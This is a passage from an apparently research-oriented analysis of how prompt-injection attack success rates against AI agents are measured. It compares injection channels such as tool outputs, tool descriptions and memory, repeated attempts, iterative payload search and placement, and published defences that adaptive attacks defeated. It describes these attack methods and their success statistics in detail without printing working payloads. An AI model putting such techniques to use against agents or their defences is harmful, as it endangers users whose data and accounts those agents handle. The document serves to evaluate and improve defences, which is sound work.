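GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of the false memories, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 that were meant to influence its later actions. Pulipaka and colleagues tested the later stages separately from storage to get enough data on them. This is a sensible way to find out where an attack fails, and it keeps sample sizes equal across models. But with this payload and these goals, an attacker's success rate against Sonnet 4.6 can't exceed 7.5%, even if the model acted on every false memory it stored.

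Multiplying averages from separate stages can also give the wrong answer. Suppose an assistant stores half of the attacker's memories but never retrieves them, and would retrieve the other half if they were stored, but never stores them. Each stage averages 50%, so multiplying gives a success rate of 25%, but the attack never works. Getting the right rate requires following each case through every stage. Pulipaka and colleagues report rates measured this way for set-ups in which a separate program manages the memory. These range from 41.0% to 73.9% for attacks on the assistant's conversation, and reach 66% for attacks on its actions in tasks closely related to the attacker's goal.

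A rate that assumes delivery can be a lower bound in some deployments. If an assistant reads every incoming email in full, anyone can guarantee delivery by sending one. For other deployments, a tester can estimate the chance of delivery and multiply the measured rate by it, provided both come from the same kinds of case.

### The objection about access

Writing a tool's description requires different access from writing a web page, so a maximum over both channels may not represent any real attacker. If one model is most vulnerable through tool descriptions and another through web pages, taking the maximum for each model combines a tool supplier's successes with a web page author's.

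This is a fair objection to many possible maxima. Syed and Yasaei tested payloads in the user's own message as well as in tools, and a maximum over those would combine an outsider's attacks with the user's own. The objection applies less to the study by Sakib and colleagues, where the attacker supplied a tool and so could choose either channel.

The answer is to calculate a separate maximum for each level of access. If C_L is the set of channels that an attacker at level L can write to, then

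M_L = average over targets of the highest p(i, c) among the channels c in C_L

The thirteen-model study gives a rough version for two levels.

| Model | Can write only to tool outputs | Supplies a tool, so can write to outputs and descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 54.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| Average of all 13 | 37.5% | 46.5% |

The first column is only approximate for outsiders, because the study placed its payloads at the end of the output from the attacker's own tool. The same text inside a genuine web page might succeed more or less often.

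A company whose agent uses only tools written in-house can reasonably plan around the first column, unless it is also considering dishonest employees or stolen accounts. A company that lets staff install tools from a public directory needs the second column. The rate there can't be lower than in the first, because a tool supplier can also do everything in the first column. Other levels can't be ordered this way. For example, one person may be able to email the agent while another can edit a shared code repository, and a maximum over both channels would describe them only if they worked together.

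### What the attacker knows

An attacker with access to more than one channel can succeed less often than in a one-channel test if they choose channels badly. Based on the Slack results for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, an attacker who always uses outputs would succeed 58% of the time, one who picks outputs or descriptions at random 54.5%, and one who knows the better channel for each model 97%. So the 58% from a test through outputs isn't a lower bound for the attacker who picks at random.

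An attacker with misleading information about a target can do worse than one with no information. When Sakib and colleagues chose each model's channel based on results from other developers' models, the attack succeeded less often than it would have with a randomly chosen channel.

In practice, the knowledge condition is fairly easy to meet. An attacker who has read the published test can repeat it without knowing which channel works best against a given model. The condition is more likely to fail when the tester used something the attacker can't look up, such as a payload adjusted to the operator's private instructions.

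The per-target maximum assumes that the attacker always makes the best choice, which requires much more knowledge. It is an upper limit for an attacker who has one attempt at each target and can use only the tested channels and payloads. Sakib and colleagues similarly describe theirs as an upper envelope over the two channels they tested. An attacker with no knowledge of the models may have a much lower success rate.

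The same per-target maximum should be a lower bound for an attacker who can practice on their own copy of the agent, if the other conditions hold. Such an attacker can learn which channel works, then rewrite and retest the payload before attacking the real target. An attacker who can only learn on the real system may send early attempts through the worse channel, and one of them may alert the user. Their success rate per attempt can therefore stay below the maximum, even when their chance of eventually succeeding is higher.

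### A "true upper bound" of 75%

Rashidi gives 75% as the "true upper bound" for the study's 20 scenarios, even for an attacker who knows which framing of the payload works best and can plant it in any tool's output. But the data-deletion counts showed that an attack succeeded in at least one of the five scenarios that supposedly resisted every framing. The tested attacks therefore succeeded in at least 16 of the 20 scenarios, or 80%.

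Correcting the count wouldn't make the figure a true upper bound. Rashidi tested only one wording of each of the neutral, helpful and persona framings, and only in the first tool's output. Rashidi also lists two kinds of framing that the study left out. One refers to what the agent has just read, so that the attacker's request looks like the natural next step, and the other disguises the request as structured data. Rashidi suggests that the first kind might succeed in some of the five scenarios, which would invalidate the bound.

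A correct count of the scenarios in which at least one tested attack succeeded would give a union rate. This rate would be an upper bound on what those attacks could achieve in those runs. If the conditions above hold, it would be another lower bound for an attacker who can write new attacks.

### Why high and low rates support different claims

If a developer claims that attackers succeed at most 5% of the time, a single well-run test with an ASR of 30% refutes the claim, even if the tester hasn't found the best attack. One success refutes a claim that an attack is impossible, as long as someone has checked that the success happened and that a real attacker could have achieved it.

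A measured rate of 1% doesn't prove the developer's claim, because the claim covers attacks that the tester didn't run. Of the 13 models that Sakib and colleagues tested, only GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash had rates below 10% for payloads in tool outputs, and both had far higher rates for payloads in descriptions.

More attempts with the same payload don't show how well a system would resist other attacks. A larger variety of attacks provides some evidence, since a system that has survived many serious attempts is probably harder to break than one that nobody has attacked. But this evidence depends on how good the attackers were, and no formula converts it into an upper bound.

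### What could supply an upper bound

Testing can give an upper bound if the attacker's choices are few enough to test them all. Suppose an attacker can influence an agent only by choosing one of 40 categories in a web form, and the agent sees nothing else that the attacker wrote. A tester can run the agent on all 40 for each task. If the agent always responds the same way to the same input, the share of tasks on which at least one category succeeds is exactly that attacker's maximum success rate on those tasks.

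If the agent's responses vary, the tester needs an upper confidence limit for each category and can then take the highest. Unlike the lower limit for a maximum, this one needs no correction for the number of categories. It can fall below the highest true rate only if the limit for the category with that rate is too low, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Showing that no category succeeds more than 1% of the time on a given task takes about 300 runs per category, all of them failures. That is 12,000 runs for the task, which is expensive but possible.

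A tester can't try every possible free-text payload. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ different texts of just ten tokens. Random sampling shows how a typical payload performs, but an attacker needs only one that works. If 300 payloads drawn at random from a list of a million all fail, a tester can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the list works, which could still be as many as 10,000 payloads.

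The other way to get an upper bound is to put the restriction outside the model, in software that the model can't override. For example, to stop an injected instruction from changing a customer's password, the bank could require the old password on a separate screen that the banking assistant can neither read nor fill in. The assistant might still obey the instruction and request the change, but the password wouldn't change unless the customer entered the old one. The bound then holds for all channels and payloads, including those that nobody has thought of, and for any number of attempts.

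The bound on password changes holds only under certain assumptions, which the developer should state. There must be no other way to change the password, such as a recovery link that the bank sends to a mailbox the agent can read. The old password must not be stored in the agent's files or messages. If the restriction is a confirmation from the customer instead of a password, the bound also depends on how often customers approve requests they shouldn't, and an attacker can write the payload to mislead them. Testers can examine these assumptions in the software and with real users, without guessing every text an attacker might write. The bound doesn't apply to other goals, so the same agent could still send the customer's transaction history to a stranger.

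## How far repeated attempts and optimised payloads raise the rate

The per-target maximum describes an attacker who picks the best channel and makes one attempt with a prewritten payload. Many attackers can also retry after a failure, rewrite the payload after seeing how the agent responded, or choose its wording and placement together. Rates are usually much higher in tests that allow these methods, but most such tests allow several at once, so it is hard to tell which one raised the rate.

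### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Researchers call such attackers "adaptive", but they use the word in two senses, which He, Wang and colleagues (2026) name separately in *PIPETTE*, a paper on training agents to resist prompt injection. A "defense-adaptive" attacker knows how the agent and its defence work, which is often what "adaptive" means in machine learning. An "iterative-adaptive" attacker, the sense used in computer security, queries the target repeatedly, watches what it does and changes the payload between attempts.

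An attacker can know the defence without iterating, for example by reading a published account of a filter and writing a single payload to get past it. Someone who tries 200 rewrites on an agent they know nothing about is iterating without knowing the defence. The "Adaptive Attack Rate" of Sakib and colleagues fits neither description well, since it involves no defence and no iteration.

For each pair of user task and attacker's goal, He and colleagues allow one iterative search method 250 attempts and another 248, whereas a conventional test uses one.

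### Repeating the same attempt

Suppose an attack on one task has probability p of success, and the attacker makes K independent attempts. All K fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K

For p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% after ten attempts and 63.4% after a hundred. The formula applies to a single task. A tester who reports a rate over many tasks has to apply it to each task and average the results, which can give a very different answer from putting the average p into the formula. The three agents below have the same single-attempt rate.

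| Chance of success per attempt | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every task | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 10% on one task in ten, 0% on the rest | 1% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| 100% on one task in a hundred, 0% on the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Repeated attempts greatly increase the share of the first agent's tasks on which at least one attack succeeds. They don't change that share for the third agent, because the first attempt already succeeds on every task where it is vulnerable. A test with one attempt per task can't distinguish the two agents. Running each task twice would begin to, because both attacks would succeed on 1% of the third agent's tasks but only 0.01% of the first agent's.

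The single-attempt rate does set limits, however. For a fixed K, each extra point of p adds less to the chance of success than the one before. Spreading a given average evenly over the tasks therefore produces the most successes, and concentrating it on a few tasks produces the fewest. If p̄ is the average single-attempt rate and S_K the share of tasks on which at least one of K attempts succeeds, then

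p̄ ≤ S_K ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)^K

S_K is a union rate over attempts instead of channels. The upper limit is the most that repetition alone could achieve, which is useful when a test combines repetition with something else.

Repeating an attack helps the attacker only if the agent's behaviour varies between runs. If the agent always responds to the same input in the same way, the attack will either succeed every time or fail every time.

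### What repetition alone did to older chat models

The clearest measurements of pure repetition come from jailbreaking, where the attacker is the user and can ask again. Huang and colleagues allowed their own method 392 responses per prompt but the rival method only one, so they did not establish how much of the higher success rate came from the extra responses. Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two Llama 2 chat models, taking 49 responses to each prompt at each of the 49 settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% at nearly all settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose with the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are.

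The spread of p explains this. At higher temperatures the chance of success fell for many prompts, but more prompts moved from practically no chance to a small one. The average hardly changed, but over 49 responses those small chances made at least one success more likely. For a single response, Huang and colleagues' conclusion that some settings make a model more vulnerable was mostly untrue. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would also have given the rival method 392 tries. That method could have supplied them, since it had produced a sequence of 500 candidate prompts and used only the last.

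They also gave Llama 2 7B Chat the 160 unaltered prompts from Chu and colleagues, 50 times each at a high temperature. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts. In the original study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on this model with about as many tries, and most had stayed below 60%. The two studies' judges weren't identical, and many of the prompts ask for nothing harmful, so the 83% is weak evidence of danger. But the result shows that a method given 50 tries should have to beat 50 plain requests before anyone credits its success to its design.

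Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeatedly put 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B at a more ordinary temperature. With one response to each, none succeeded by any of their three judging methods. With 100 responses to each, all 50 requests succeeded by a keyword check, which counts any response without a standard refusal phrase, and 25 (50%) succeeded by a language-model judge. Some responses were incoherent or off-topic, so the keyword figure is far too high, and the judge's figure may also include false positives.

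If the 50% is roughly right, then by the inequality, an average chance of success as low as 0.7% per response could produce it, if the chance were the same for every request. A test with one response to each of the 50 requests would then record no successes about 70% of the time.

The number of attempts can also affect which attack looks stronger. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on another model, Vicuna. One rewrites the request, and the other sets it inside a fictional story. The rewriting attack's success rate was 32 percentage points higher when it could generate up to 25 responses and the story attack only one, but 50 points lower when each could generate at most five. The second comparison also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

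Llama 2 dates from 2023 and Vicuna is about as old, so neither result shows how a current model would respond to plain repetition. An attacker who plants text in a web page also usually cannot repeat the attempt at will, because the agent has to return to the page and read it again.

### Revising the payload against current browser agents

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested iteration on newer models used as browser agents, which read web pages and act on them for a user. Most of the prompt injections in its benchmark come from real websites, where a deployed browser agent encountered them between September 2025 and September 2026. Each test begins with the original injection. If it fails, one language model reviews the run to find out why, and another revises the injection. The revision may change the injection's wording, formatting and position on the page, but not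 the user's task or the rest of the page. The test environment is reset before each attempt, and the search stops at the first success or after 64 attempts.

The table gives results for seven agents on 1,024 tasks. Its third column shows the most that 64 plain repeats could have achieved, calculated by applying the upper limit above to the original injection's rate.

| Agent's model | Original injection, one attempt | Limit for 64 repeats of the original | Revised, up to 64 attempts |
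|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 31% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 85% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 31% | 95.41% |

On a fixed test, all seven would have appeared nearly immune, and GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 would have scored almost the same, although they are 30 points apart after revision.

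The main results include no run that simply repeats the original injection 64 times, so they don't directly separate the effect of repetition from that of revision. For three of the agents, the limit on what repetition could achieve still shows that revision must account for much of the increase. Repeating the original injection could not have taken GPT-5.5 beyond about 27%, or Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 beyond about 31%. Their original rates come from only five or six successes each, but even at the 95% upper limits of those rates, repetition could have reached only about 50%. For the other four agents, the limit is too high to show whether revision contributed. Repetition could in principle explain Sonnet 5's whole increase, although it's more likely that the original injections kept succeeding on the same few tasks.

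The attacker's goal made a large difference to the success rate. Some goals only required the agent to give a changed answer, while others required it to change something in an application. Attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded on 40.57% of the tasks with answer goals and 7.90% of those with application goals. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 81.43% and 28.52%. For the other five models, they were 59% to 91% even on application goals. AgentDojo's goals mostly require an action, so the application-goal rates are the better comparison with results from that benchmark.

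The agents were also vulnerable on many of the same tasks. The search ran separately for each agent, yet it succeeded against all seven on 284 tasks. It succeeded against Sonnet 5 on about 314 tasks, and on about 90% of those it also succeeded against the other six agents.

Chen and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with the original injections but not with revised ones. Their adaptive results therefore don't show how well the strongest current models would resist revised injections.

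### Finding a payload and using it again

If an attacker succeeds on the 40th attempt, the payload that worked may fail the next time, because agents vary between runs. The share of tasks on which a search finds a success is therefore a different measure from the success rate of the payload it finds. The share of tasks matters when the attacker can keep editing a page that the agent visits daily, since one success at any point is enough. If the attacker instead practises on their own copy of the agent and then sends a single email, the payload's success rate matters, because the payload has to work again.

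Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested optimised payloads on 80 pairs of user and injection tasks from AgentDojo. To optimise the payloads, they used a search in which one language model writes candidates, another scores the agent's reaction, and only the best candidates go forward. They ran the search four times with different random seeds and tested each resulting payload six times. They compared payloads fitted to a single pair with "universal" payloads, which they optimised over 18 training pairs for use on any task.

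Against OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025), fitted and universal payloads had almost the same success rate per run, at 4.5% and 4.7%. But fitted payloads succeeded at least once on about 14% of the pairs, and universal payloads on 30%. Dividing the per-run rates by these shares shows that, on the pairs where they ever worked, fitted payloads succeeded in about a third of runs and universal ones in about a sixth. The choice of payload would therefore matter little to an attacker with one attempt, but one with many attempts would succeed on about twice as many pairs by using universal payloads.

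The paper labels these figures Success@N with N = 4, where N is the number of searches. Four attempts per pair at an average of 4.7% could give at most about 17.5%, so the 30% makes sense only if all 24 runs count. That total excludes the attempts made during the search. He et al. used the same search with the same settings and put it at 250 attempts per pair, so four searches for a fitted payload could use up to about 1,000. "Success over N attempts" is hard to interpret unless the tester says whether N counts searches, final runs or every query to the target.

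GPT-5's rate of about 5% per run and GPT-5.5's 65% in the browser test were measured too differently for the gap to suggest that GPT-5.5 is more vulnerable to attack. The browser test counted any success during the search and included the easier answer goals. For GPT-5, Hofer and colleagues counted only runs made after the search had finished, and their goals required the right tool calls.

### The search sets its own ceiling

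A low rate after a long search can mean that the agent is robust or that the search was poor. Hofer and colleagues found signs of a poor search. The model that scored candidates looked only at the agent's first response, and its predictions of success against GPT-5 were right 29.4% of the time, so the search could stop at payloads that didn't work. Using GPT-5 instead of the smaller GPT-5-mini to write the payloads raised the rate for universal payloads from 0.4% to 4.7% against GPT-5 and from 10.7% to 45.2% against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The gains for fitted payloads were smaller, from 2.8% to 4.5% against GPT-5 and from 36.6% to 44.6% against Qwen3-4B.

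More access to the target didn't always make the search more successful. A method that used Qwen3-4B's gradients to choose each change did no better than one that made changes at random. Against Qwen3-4B, the search that used only the agent's behaviour succeeded about twice as often as the gradient method. The gradient and random methods also need many more attempts than an attacker could make on a live system.

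*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) finds a similar pattern in a multi-round benchmark, where one language model attacks another across 21 scenarios for up to 15 rounds. The attacker sees the defender's earlier responses, but the defender has no memory of previous rounds, so the attacker can't wear it down over a conversation. Success rates rise from 0% to 1% when only the first round is counted to between 8.3% and 19.0% when all 15 are. Fifteen independent tries with an average success rate of 1% would succeed at least once in at most 14% of cases, so repetition could explain much of the increase but probably not the top of the range.

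Jain and colleagues pooled the results of three attacking models and found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successes as the best attacker had found alone. A test with one attacking model may therefore miss successes that another model would have found, just as a test with one channel may miss those possible through another.

Longer searches with one attacker may not fill that gap. He et al. studied two attackers trained by trial and error on 560 pairs, and found that both settled on a few approaches and kept rewording them. To check this, they had a language model describe how each successful payload worked, reduced the descriptions to a small set of recurring strategies, and scored from 0 to 1 how well that set explained attacks from another source. Against Qwen3-4B, the score for one attacker stayed near 0.20 however long it trained, while an attacker rewarded for new strategies reached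 about 0.60. The scores depend on a language model's judgement of what counts as the same strategy, but they suggest that the attempts in a long search are far from independent, and that a success rate may stop rising only because the search has stopped finding new strategies.

The success rate also depends on which payloads a search covers. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran comparable searches over two forms of payload and found average success rates of 32.8% and 61.4% across seven models.

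### Choosing the place and the payload together

In the browser test, the search could move the payload within a page. Guo and colleagues studied placement more directly, using the web pages, files, emails and other locations in their long tasks. They first tested whether a capable model can predict where a payload will work. GPT-5.4 read each task and ranked the available locations. They compared this ranking with a fixed list, ordered by how often the same payload had succeeded in each kind of location in earlier tests. For the AgentDojo tasks, web pages were at the top of the list and emails at the bottom.

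GPT-5.4 did not reliably choose better than the list. With one attempt on the AgentDojo tasks, the list's first choice succeeded 53% of the time and GPT-5.4's succeeded 42% of the time. GPT-5.4 did better on office tasks for some numbers of attempts, and the two were about equal on coding tasks. A tester who asks a strong model to choose the most dangerous channel may miss it, and would do better to start from past results if any exist. GPT-5.4 had no feedback between attempts, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would choose after seeing a few failures.

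They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to attack GPT-4o. In the first stage it learned to write payloads while the fixed list determined where they went, and in the second it also learned to choose where to put them. When both versions chose their own placements, the second-stage attacker's success rate on attacker goals absent from training was 20.7 to 24.8 percentage points higher than the first-stage attacker's, depending on the training settings. On unseen user tasks it was 4.6 to 48.1 points higher.

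Those gains overstate the benefit of training the attacker to choose the place. The first-stage attacker was a weak baseline because the list had overridden its own choices, so it had never had any feedback on them. When it went back to using the list, it did about as well as the second-stage attacker on unseen goals (averages of 50.4% and 50.0% over four settings) and somewhat better on unseen tasks (73.1% and 66.3%). Placement clearly matters, but using a short list of past success rates helped at least as much as the extra training.

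Another comparison nearly separates the effect of where the payload is placed from the effect of what it says. The rates are for GPT-4o and include only runs in which it read the payload.

| Payload | Place | Unseen goals | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | Random | 25.6% | 38.8% |
| Fixed template | From the list | 34.7% | 77.1% |
| Trained | From the list | 62.7% | 81.8% |

On unseen goals, putting the payload in a better place raised the success rate by 9.1 points, and using a better payload added another 28.0. On unseen tasks, the better place added 38.3 points and the better payload 4.7. The exact sizes of these gains are uncertain because the test sets had only 30 and 24 combinations of task and goal. The table also doesn't include the trained payload in a random place, so it is unclear whether a good payload makes the place less important or whether each works best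 with the other.

### Channel choice and search compared

Repeated attempts with revised payloads usually seem to raise the rate more than choosing the better channel does, based on the largest test of revision and the largest matched comparison of channels. In the thirteen-model study, which used a fixed payload and one attempt, choosing the better of two channels for each target raised the average rate from 37.5% to 46.5%. In the browser test, up to 64 attempts with revision raised the average over seven agents from about 2% to 79%. The two gains aren't directly comparable, because the browser test started lower and so had more room to rise, allowed many more attempts, and also varied the payload's position on the page. For some models, such as Gemini 3 Flash, changing only the channel has a very large effect.

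Separate teams raised the attack success rate on GPT-5.4 from about zero to about 30%, one by changing the channel and the other by changing the payload. Fixed payloads in tool outputs almost never worked on the model in AgentDojo tasks, but Sakib and colleagues reached 29.4% by moving theirs to a tool's description. Guo and colleagues kept theirs in the content that tools return but used payloads from the attacker they had trained on GPT-4o, and succeeded in 10 of 30 cases (33.3%). Fixed templates in the same places never succeeded, so the whole of that gain came from the payload.

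None of these studies put the trained payloads into tool descriptions. If the two results applied to the same tasks, an attacker who could use either route would succeed on between 33% and 63% of them, depending on how much the successes overlap. Combining the two routes might raise the rate further.

Measuring the effects of channel choice and payload search would take four rates on the same targets. Let R(0,0) be the rate for a fixed payload in a fixed channel, R(1,0) the rate when the attacker may choose the channel, R(0,1) the rate when the attacker may search for a better payload in the fixed channel, and R(1,1) the rate when the attacker may do both. The total shortfall of the ordinary test is R(1,1) − R(0,0). Channel choice adds R(1,0) − R(0,0) for an attacker with a fixed payload, and R(1,1) − R(0,1) for one who already searches. These two amounts can differ greatly, so there is no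 single way to divide the shortfall between channel choice and search. The number of attempts must also be the same with and without channel choice, or the effect of extra attempts will be counted as an effect of channel choice.

None of the studies here reports all four rates across tool outputs and tool descriptions. The thirteen-model study gives R(0,0) and R(1,0), and the browser test gives something like R(0,0) and R(0,1), but they used different agents and tasks. The missing rate hardly matters where search already succeeds on almost every task. A second channel could add at most 4.6 points to Kimi K2's 95.41%, but up to 69 points for Sonnet 5, which resisted on more than two-thirds of the tasks.

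## What one-channel tests do to claims about defences and rankings

People mostly quote attack success rates (ASRs) to compare models, or to compare an agent with and without a defence. Such a comparison can be wrong even when both rates are accurate, because the test may miss more of one system's weaknesses than the other's.

### How often two models change places

In tests of attacks through tool outputs, Gemini 3 Flash looks safer than GPT-4.1, with an attack success rate of 8.8% compared with 54.9%. The ranking reverses for attacks through tool descriptions, which succeed 74.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 6.8% against GPT-4.1. When an attacker can use either channel, the two models have almost the same attack success rate on the Slack tasks, but GPT-4.1's rate is 20 percentage points lower over all four suites.

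Sakib and colleagues compared all 78 pairs of models in their panel of thirteen. In 35 pairs, or 44.9% (95% interval 39.7% to 52.6%), the model that was safer when attacked through outputs was less safe when attacked through descriptions. About half the pairs would reverse if the two rankings were unrelated, so a model's rank through outputs was of very little use in predicting its rank through descriptions.

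Many of these reversals are small, however. In the published averages, only 18 of the 35 reversed pairs differ by more than ten points in both channels. Gemini 3 Flash is in ten of those 18, and GPT-5.4 is in another three. Of the 55 pairs that include neither model, 19 still reverse, but only five by more than ten points in both channels. The ranking is unstable across the panel, but most of the reversals large enough to matter to a buyer involve Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.4.

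The output ranking is a better guide to how models compare against an attacker who can use both channels. When Sakib and colleagues ranked the models by the higher rate in each suite, only 15 of the 78 pairs (19.2%) changed order from the output ranking. Gemini 3 Flash accounts for 11 of the 15, because it goes from second safest to least safe. GPT-5.4 drops only from safest to second safest, although its rate rises from 0% to 29.4%. A one-channel test can therefore get the order roughly right but the rates badly wrong. However, a buyer could not have told from the output results that Gemini was the exception.

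### Why two lower bounds don't give an order

Suppose the measured rates L_A and L_B are valid lower bounds on an attacker's true success rates, α_A and α_B. Let g be the shortfall, the part of each true rate that the test missed, so that α = L + g. Then

α_A − α_B = (L_A − L_B) + (g_A − g_B)

A one-channel test ranks two models correctly only if the difference in their shortfalls, the amounts by which the test understates their true attack success rates, doesn't outweigh the difference in their measured rates. When attacks come only through outputs, the measured rate for Gemini 3 Flash is 46.1 points lower than for GPT-4.1. Adding one more channel reveals a shortfall of 65.8 points for Gemini and none for GPT-4.1, so for an attacker who can use both channels, Gemini's true rate is 19.7 points higher.

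Two lower bounds can't show which true rate is higher, because either could be far below the true rate. To prove that A is safer than B, a tester needs an upper bound on A's rate that is below the lower bound on B's. A weaker argument is that both bounds probably fall short of the true rates by similar amounts, which may be reasonable for two versions of one model but needs evidence. A tester can also limit the claim to the tested channel and payload, where there is no shortfall.

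### Defences that protect one channel

The same equation applies when A is an agent with a defence and B is the same agent without it. Sakib and colleagues tested three of AgentDojo's defences on three models, using the banking suite. The first defence repeats the user's request in the prompt. The second, spotlighting, puts delimiters around the text that tools return, to help the model distinguish it from the user's request. The third, a tool filter, first inspects the tool descriptions and then withholds some tools from the agent.

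| Defence | ASR, tool output | ASR, tool description | User tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeated request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Spotlighting | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Tool filter | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

A developer who tested only tool outputs could claim that repeating the request stops more than two in five otherwise successful attacks, while one who tested only tool descriptions would conclude that it stops none and might make matters slightly worse. The first claim is correct for an attacker who can write only to tool outputs. But an attacker who supplies a tool would usually choose descriptions against these models anyway, so the defence does not protect against that attacker.

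Repeating the request also makes the output test more misleading. This defence widens the gap between the rate through outputs and the higher rate through descriptions from 33 points to 44. Any defence that works only in the tested channel has this effect, because it lowers the measured rate without limiting the attacker's other options.

Spotlighting hardly worked in either channel. Sakib and colleagues write that both prompt-level defences substantially reduce attacks through outputs, but spotlighting only lowered the success rate of those attacks from 18.1% to 17.4%. Someone who saw only the 17.4% might credit the defence with resistance that the models already had.

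The tool filter stopped every attack in both channels, but it also cut task completion. The completion rates correspond to 31 of 48 user tasks without a defence and 13 of 48 with the filter. An agent with no tools would also have an ASR of 0%. The filter's 0% ASR also comes from tests with only one payload, and because the filter reads tool descriptions, an attacker could try writing a description that gets past it.

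Wang, who tracked payloads with unique strings, also tested four defences. Each was designed for a different channel, so all four failed on at least one, even though the attacker did not adapt. A designer who tested only the intended channel could honestly report that such a defence worked.

One response is to combine defences that cover different channels. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) does this for systems of several cooperating agents. Signed messages protect the channel between agents, a sanitiser cleans text that comes from tools, and limits on each agent's privileges block escalation. An anomaly detector then looks for attacks that got past the rest. Together, the four defences cut the average success rate from 31.2% to 4.2% across 14 attack routes, with 50 payloads for each.

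An attacker doesn't have to spread attacks evenly over 14 routes, though. An average of 4.2% could mean about 59% on one route and zero on the others, or about 29% on each of two and zero on the rest. The paper attributes the remaining successes to direct injections with an unfamiliar structure and indirect ones in formats that the structural check doesn't flag. If each kind came through a single route, at least one of those routes would have a success rate of 29% or more.

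### Defences that fail when the payload changes

A defence can also fail in the channel it was built for. *AgentDojo* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, warned that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack, and called for adaptive tests. Developers still report results on the benchmark's fixed attacks. *PromptArmor* (2025), for instance, reports an ASR of 0.00% on AgentDojo, compared with 54.53% without a defence, and calls this a perfect defence.

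*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates (ASRs) near zero. MetaSecAlign, for example, had an ASR of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
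| StruQ | Trains the model to resist prompt injection | 100% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised prompt against jailbreaks | 98% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist prompt injection | 96% |
| Spotlighting | Marks off text in the prompt | above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | above 95% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect attacks with a separate model | above 90% each |
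| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret test task | above 80% |
| MELON | Repeats the run with a different request and compares tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |
| PIGuard | Detects attacks with a separate model | 71% |

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) states in its abstract that Nasr and colleagues' attacks broke all twelve defences at success rates over 90%. Nasr and colleagues claim only "above 90% for most" and give no count. Nine of the rates in their text are above 90%, or ten if MELON's attacker knows the defence. Their table can't be used to rank the defences, because the rates come from four benchmarks and several models, and Data Sentinel's is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task.

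Eight of the twelve tests used AgentDojo, with 80 pairs that each combined a user task with an attacker's goal. In all eight, Nasr and colleagues ran a search in which one language model rewrote the payload and another scored the result, with up to 800 queries per pair. The payload always arrived in the result of a tool call. The table below compares AgentDojo's standard fixed attack with this search on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

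| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 mini, fixed | GPT-5 mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

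For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack ranked the defences in roughly the right order. Of the 28 comparisons between two rows, only three reversed under the search, and two of those involved Model Armor. But the fixed attack badly understated how often attacks could succeed. MELON and PIGuard appeared to stop everything in the fixed results, whereas the search succeeded on 89% and 71% of the pairs, respectively.

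The fixed attack couldn't be used to rank the defences for GPT-5 mini because it never worked, even with no defence. It therefore revealed neither the undefended model's vulnerability nor any benefit from the defences. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the two prompting defences offer no improvement over an undefended model. Their figures for GPT-5 mini suggest an exception, since spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. But the search's results vary a lot from run to run, and they expect that a larger budget would achieve a high rate against this model too.

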